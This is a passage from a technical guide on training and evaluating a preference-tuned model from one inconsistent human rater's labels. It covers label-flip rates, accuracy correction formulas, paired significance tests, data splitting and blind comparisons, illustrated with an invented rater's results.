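The rater can judge the doubtful pairs again, which is impossible with a dataset of strangers' choices. She trains a model, lists the labels to which it assigns the lowest probability, and mixes those pairs into a later sitting as blind repeats with the sides swapped. The repeats are blind because people readily defend a choice they never made. She then corrects only the labels she reverses.

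At a flip rate of 0.04, RW-DPO would flag about 36 of her labels if it flagged them at the rates it showed with the language model and 10% flips. Only four of those would be flips, so automatic correction would weaken 32 correct labels, whereas asking her again takes about an hour.

A single reversal is not enough to replace a label. Suppose she goes against her usual choice 4% of the time on clear pairs. If she repeats a flagged clear pair and chooses differently, there is about a 74% chance that the first label was wrong. If a third judgment agrees with the second, the chance rises to 99%. On close pairs, where she goes against her usual choice 17% of the time, the first label is still more likely right than wrong after one reversal, so she should keep both labels. To save time, she could repeat only the flagged pairs that she had rated clear, perhaps 16 of the 36.

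Repeating only flagged pairs biases the data towards what the model already predicts, because every correction moves the data that way and slips that agree with the model are never reviewed. She should mix in some unflagged pairs and compare the reversal rates. After a gap of two or more sittings, she reversed 35% of randomly chosen pairs. If she reverses flagged pairs no more often than that, the flags do not identify slips.

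None of the comparisons above checked a method's flags against repeated judgments by the same person. They used artificial flips. The closest human evidence comes from MultiPref, where several annotators judged each pair. PLC-DPO's average weight for "tied" was 0.081 when all the annotators agreed and 0.100 when most of them called the pair a tie. The difference is in the expected direction, but it concerns disagreement between people rather than inconsistency in one person's choices.

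The invented rater can run a small version of the missing test with the 50 pairs she judged twice in one sitting. She trains on the other pairs and her first judgment of each repeated pair, then checks whether the method flags the nine labels she later reversed more often than it flags other labels. With so few reversals, the test could identify only a very good or very bad method. Until a method passes such a test on her data, it is safer to use its flags only to choose which pairs to judge again.

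## Checking the trained model against an inconsistent rater

To test the trained model, the invented rater compares its predictions with labels she kept out of training. She made those labels too, so they contain the same kinds of slips and close calls as the rest. When a prediction and a label disagree, either may be wrong.

Suppose the flip rate is the same on every pair. The model's true accuracy is the share of pairs on which it predicts the choice she would make without a slip. The formula that limited the flip rate on her most predictable pairs also gives the score to expect:

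measured accuracy = epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon) × true accuracy.

If the rater flips 10% of choices, a model with a true accuracy of 85% scores 78%, and a perfect model scores 90%. A true lead of 10 points over another model shrinks to 8, but the better model still scores higher on average. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) relates accuracy on noisy labels to accuracy on clean ones for any number of classes.

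Choosing epsilon for a training loss meant separating slips from close calls. Testing doesn't require this, because she mainly wants the model to predict her usual choice, and her retest error rate of 0.10 estimates how often a label goes against that choice for any reason. She can therefore use e in place of epsilon and solve for the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

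*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version of this correction for language models that grade answers. Its confidence interval allows for uncertainty in both the grader's error rates and the test score. With 60 test pairs and an error rate estimated from 50 repeats, a measured accuracy of 78% gives an estimated true accuracy of 85%, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 99%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the grader is poor. At an error rate of 0.4, it would multiply any sampling error in the score by five.

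### Errors on close pairs

The rater's retest error rate is 0.02 on clear pairs and 0.17 on close ones, and the model will probably also do worse on close pairs. Suppose it predicts her usual choice on 95% of clear pairs and 77% of close ones, for 85% overall. It would then match 79% of her recorded choices, slightly more than the 78% expected if her errors were spread evenly across all pairs. The difference arises because she errs more often on pairs the model gets wrong, and her error then makes her choice agree with the model's prediction.

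The overall score hardly changes, but a perfect model would score 98% on clear pairs and only 83% on close ones. If 26 of the 60 test pairs are clear, those 26 measure accuracy on clear pairs about as precisely as all 60 measure overall accuracy. She should report the two groups separately, dividing the pairs by the strength ratings she gave before she saw any predictions.

Errors that the rater shares with the model are more misleading. Suppose she sometimes picks the longer answer without reading properly, and the model has learned to favour long answers. Her errors will then often match the model's. If her labels match 30% of its wrong predictions and differ from 10% of its right ones, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will score 72%. It would score 66% if her labels were wrong 10% of the time whether or not the model was right. No correction based on her retest error rate can remove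 this bias.

### Which differences 60 pairs can show

With 60 pairs and a measured accuracy of 78%, the standard error is 5.3 points. If she tested two models on separate sets of 60 pairs, their scores would have to differ by about 15 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

She can do better by testing both models on the same pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend this, because much of the chance variation from the choice of questions then affects both models equally. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, uses only the pairs on which the models disagree and checks whether one model wins more of them than expected by chance. Across 40 comparisons of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions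 as an unpaired test.

Even so, with only 60 pairs, a difference of less than six pairs, or 10 points, between two models cannot reach the usual 5% significance level. If the models disagree on five pairs and one of them wins all five, the probability of so lopsided a result by chance is 6%. With six out of six, it is 3%.

A formula in *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for systems that route requests, gives the smallest difference that a test will usually detect. If two models disagree on a share d of n pairs, it is about 2.8 × sqrt(d/n) for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level. (*PolyRoute* itself uses the stricter 1% level, which raises 2.8 to 3.42.)

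| Test pairs | Models disagree on 10% | Models disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Not detectable | 16 points |
| 310 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 4 points |

The top left entry has no number because the formula gives 11 points, and models that disagree on 10% of pairs can't differ by more than 10 points. She could reach the second row by predicting all 310 pairs with the five-part scheme she used to limit her flip rate, but this would take five training runs for each loss.

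The real differences between losses are probably smaller than this. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports that, with 10% of the training labels flipped, accuracy measured against correct labels was 65.5% for plain DPO, 65.6% for cDPO and 65.3% for rDPO. She would need about 2,000 test pairs to detect a 2-point difference between models that disagree on 10% of pairs. She can use accuracy on 60 pairs to catch a failed training run, but not to determine which of these losses is best.

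### How accuracy can survive corrupted labels

A model's accuracy can also stay nearly constant while its training data get much worse. Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment, trained reward models on Anthropic's HH dataset after randomly reversing up to half of its 160,800 training labels. Wu used DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text-reading network with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion. The 8,552 test labels were left unchanged.

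The average margin, the reward difference between the chosen and rejected answers, halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The flip model predicts that this happens at about 25% for close pairs, since flipping a fraction epsilon of the labels multiplies small reward differences by 1 − 2 epsilon. Accuracy fell far more slowly. DeBERTa lost 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Its accuracy dropped to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

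Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, and randomly flipping labels shrinks most reward differences well before it reverses them. With 10% of training labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. But judged by the test labels, about 5% of pairs went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong, so the changes nearly cancelled. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar robustness in a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Replacing a quarter of the training labels with random ones lowered its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.3% to 80.4%.

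The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Wu also reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, and separately the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, and DeBERTa changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, and DeBERTa changed its ranking on 23%. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing disproportionately to what a reward model learns.

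This result is less alarming than it sounds for a rater whose errors are concentrated on close pairs, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas someone who clicked at random on close pairs would reverse about half. The result also fits badly with Bradley-Terry, under which reversing labels on evenly balanced pairs should do no harm. Perhaps many of the low-margin pairs were hard for the model to judge even though people had a clear preference. In that case, the experiment shows the harm from systematically wrong labels on difficult material and is weaker evidence about ordinary indecision.

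Corrupted labels also made the reward models rely more on length. In DeBERTa, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. At 50% corruption, picking no longer improved the score, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence of better answers when the reward model was trained on faulty labels.

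### What carries over to DPO

Wu didn't test DPO, but the language-model experiment in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* shows a similar pattern. Flipping 30% of the labels cut plain DPO's win rate from 50% to 34.5% but lowered its accuracy on correct labels by only 1.4 points. After a single pass through the data, accuracy rose slightly with the flip rate while the win rate fell. The win rate may overstate the harm for a personal model because the judge reflects general tastes, but stable accuracy still doesn't guarantee that the answers are as good as before.

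The rater should therefore also look at margins on held-out pairs. Average margins aren't comparable between losses, because cDPO keeps them small by design and rDPO inflates them. Checking whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy is more useful. She averages the probability that the model gives to its own predictions, adjusts for label flips, and compares the result with the measured accuracy. If the average is 93% and the flip rate is 0.04, about 90% of the predictions should match her labels. On 60 pairs, a score of 68% would be more than five standard errors too low. The check can therefore expose an overconfident model even when there are too few pairs for a comparison of accuracies to show anything.

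So far, a prediction has counted as right if the DPO margin on the recorded choice was positive, which means that training shifted the odds towards the chosen answer. The model may still be more likely to write the rejected one. Suppose the reference model was about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected answer, a difference of 10 in log-probability. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 0.5 reduces that factor to about 150, and only a margin above 1 makes the chosen answer more likely.

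*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO often lowers the loss without correcting the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. When Pythia-2.8B, a small model, was trained with DPO, its validation loss was lowest when fewer than 10% of those pairs had been corrected. Early in training, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose together with the win rate of the model's answers. Once the model had moved far from the reference, the share kept rising while the win rate fell, so testing on held-out pairs can't replace reading the model's answers.

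### Splitting the data

A random split of the 400 judgments would put some repeated pairs in both the training and test data. A model that had memorised her first choice on such a pair would match her second choice 82% of the time when both were made in the same sitting, without having learned anything about her taste. All copies of a pair therefore belong in the same set. All pairs from one prompt also belong in the same set because they share answers. The 15 comparisons about mortgages, for example, use the same six answers.

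*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left its repeats out of both training and evaluation, and put all of each participant's judgments in one set or the other, so its model was tested on people it hadn't seen. With one rater, the nearest equivalent is to hold out whole sittings. Otherwise, judgments from one hurried evening would appear in both sets, and the model could score well by learning the rater's mood that evening.

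The invented rater holds out her fourth and eighth sittings for testing. She drops any pairs from them that she also judged on other days or that share a prompt with the training data, which leaves 30 pairs from each sitting. If the model scores much lower on the eighth sitting than on the fourth, her taste may have changed. But with so few pairs, the gap would have to exceed about 20 points to be distinguishable from chance.

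If she tries ten settings and keeps the one with the best score, that score will be too high, because she has partly selected for luck. She should then keep those settings unchanged, train the final model on all her labels, and judge it on new prompts.

### Blind comparisons by the same rater

The most direct test is for her to compare answers from the old and new models without knowing which is which. In *PRISM-X*, 530 people who had rated model answers about two years earlier returned for a blind comparison of four models, including one tuned with a version of DPO that learned from each person's ratings. The researchers randomised the models' positions on the screen and gave them new anonymous names in every trial.

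Participants chose the personally tuned model's opening answer in 31.8% of trials and the untuned model's in 22.0%, so the personal model won 59% of the choices that went to either of the two. A model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings came close behind, at 28.5%. The tuned models wrote longer answers, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length reduced the personal model's lead over the untuned one, but the lead remained significant.

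The rater can run her own version like this:

1. She writes 60 new prompts of the kind she normally uses, and a script gets one answer from each model with the same settings.
2. The script shuffles the prompts, randomises the sides and hides the models' names.
3. She judges 15 pairs on each of four days, at a total cost of about two hours, and notes her mood before each session.
4. She repeats some of the pairs on a later day with the sides swapped.
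5. She counts the wins only after the last session, so that she can't stop when the new model happens to be ahead.

The new model needs at least 39 wins out of 60 to reach the 5% significance level. If she truly prefers its answers on 70% of prompts but chooses the wrong answer 10% of the time, its expected win rate falls to 66%, and it will reach 39 wins about 60% of the time. If she prefers its answers on 60% of prompts, which is closer to the *PRISM-X* result, it will reach 39 wins about one time in six. A result of 35 wins would be consistent with either a useful improvement or no improvement.

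A language model judge would give her more comparisons, but they would not measure her own taste. When GPT-4o played the participants in *PRISM-X* and ranked the same conversations, it picked their favourite model 40.1% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

### Comparing the model with her own consistency

Her agreement with herself helps her judge what a good score is, although a model that always predicts her usual choice can exceed it. If her error rate is the same on every pair and her retest agreement is R, the best possible score is

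(1 + sqrt(2R − 1)) / 2.

If a rater makes the same choice 82% of the time when a pair is repeated within a sitting, the ceiling on the model's agreement with that rater is 90%. For correlations, the ceiling is the square root of the ratings' reliability, as in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026).

For held-out sittings, her agreement across days is the fairer comparison, because the model can't know what mood she was in. She repeated 65% of her choices on a later day, so a model could match at most about 77% of her choices if they vary around a stable usual one. This estimate is rough because it comes from 40 pairs, but a score in the low seventies could be close to the best possible.

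A score well above the ceiling is suspicious. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences with five raters per pair, treats accuracy above 78% as a probable sign of leaked test data or misaligned labels. If the ceiling is 90%, a model at that ceiling has about a 1% chance of getting 59 or 60 out of 60 predictions right.

### From symptoms to next steps

The invented rater trains one model using cDPO with epsilon at 0.18, and another using several passes of plain DPO. She then trains a final model on all her labels with the fixed cDPO settings and compares it blind with the reference model. The final model wins 37 of 60 comparisons. This is encouraging, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The table gives her other results.

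| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step | The invented rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two losses score within 10 points of each other | Too few test pairs | Choose by confidence and blind comparison | cDPO 43 of 60, plain DPO 41: no visible difference |
| Confidence far above accuracy | Memorised labels | Train for fewer steps or smooth more | Plain DPO: 93% confident, 68% right. cDPO: 74% and 72% |
| Margins near zero, accuracy near chance | Many flips, or moods that cancel out | Compare reversals within and between sittings | Not seen |
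| Good on clear pairs, poor on close ones | Close calls | Accept it, or repeat the close pairs that matter most | 23 of 26 clear pairs right, 20 of 34 close ones |
| Nearly every prediction right | Test pairs or prompts in the training data | Redo the split | Not seen |
| Much worse on the latest sitting | Lasting change of preference | Judge older pairs again before discounting them | 22 of 30 on the fourth sitting, 21 of 30 on the eighth |
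| Good held-out score, but the new model loses blind comparisons | Model too far from the reference, or labels that reward the wrong quality | Try an earlier checkpoint or a larger beta, then reread the losing answers | Not seen |
| New model wins mainly when its answer is longer | Training on length | Compare again with a length limit for both models | Won 31 of 42 when longer, 6 of 18 otherwise |
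| New model loses on particular days | Mood | Add the mood word to prompts and test again | Won 5 of 15 on a hurried day, 32 of 45 on the others |
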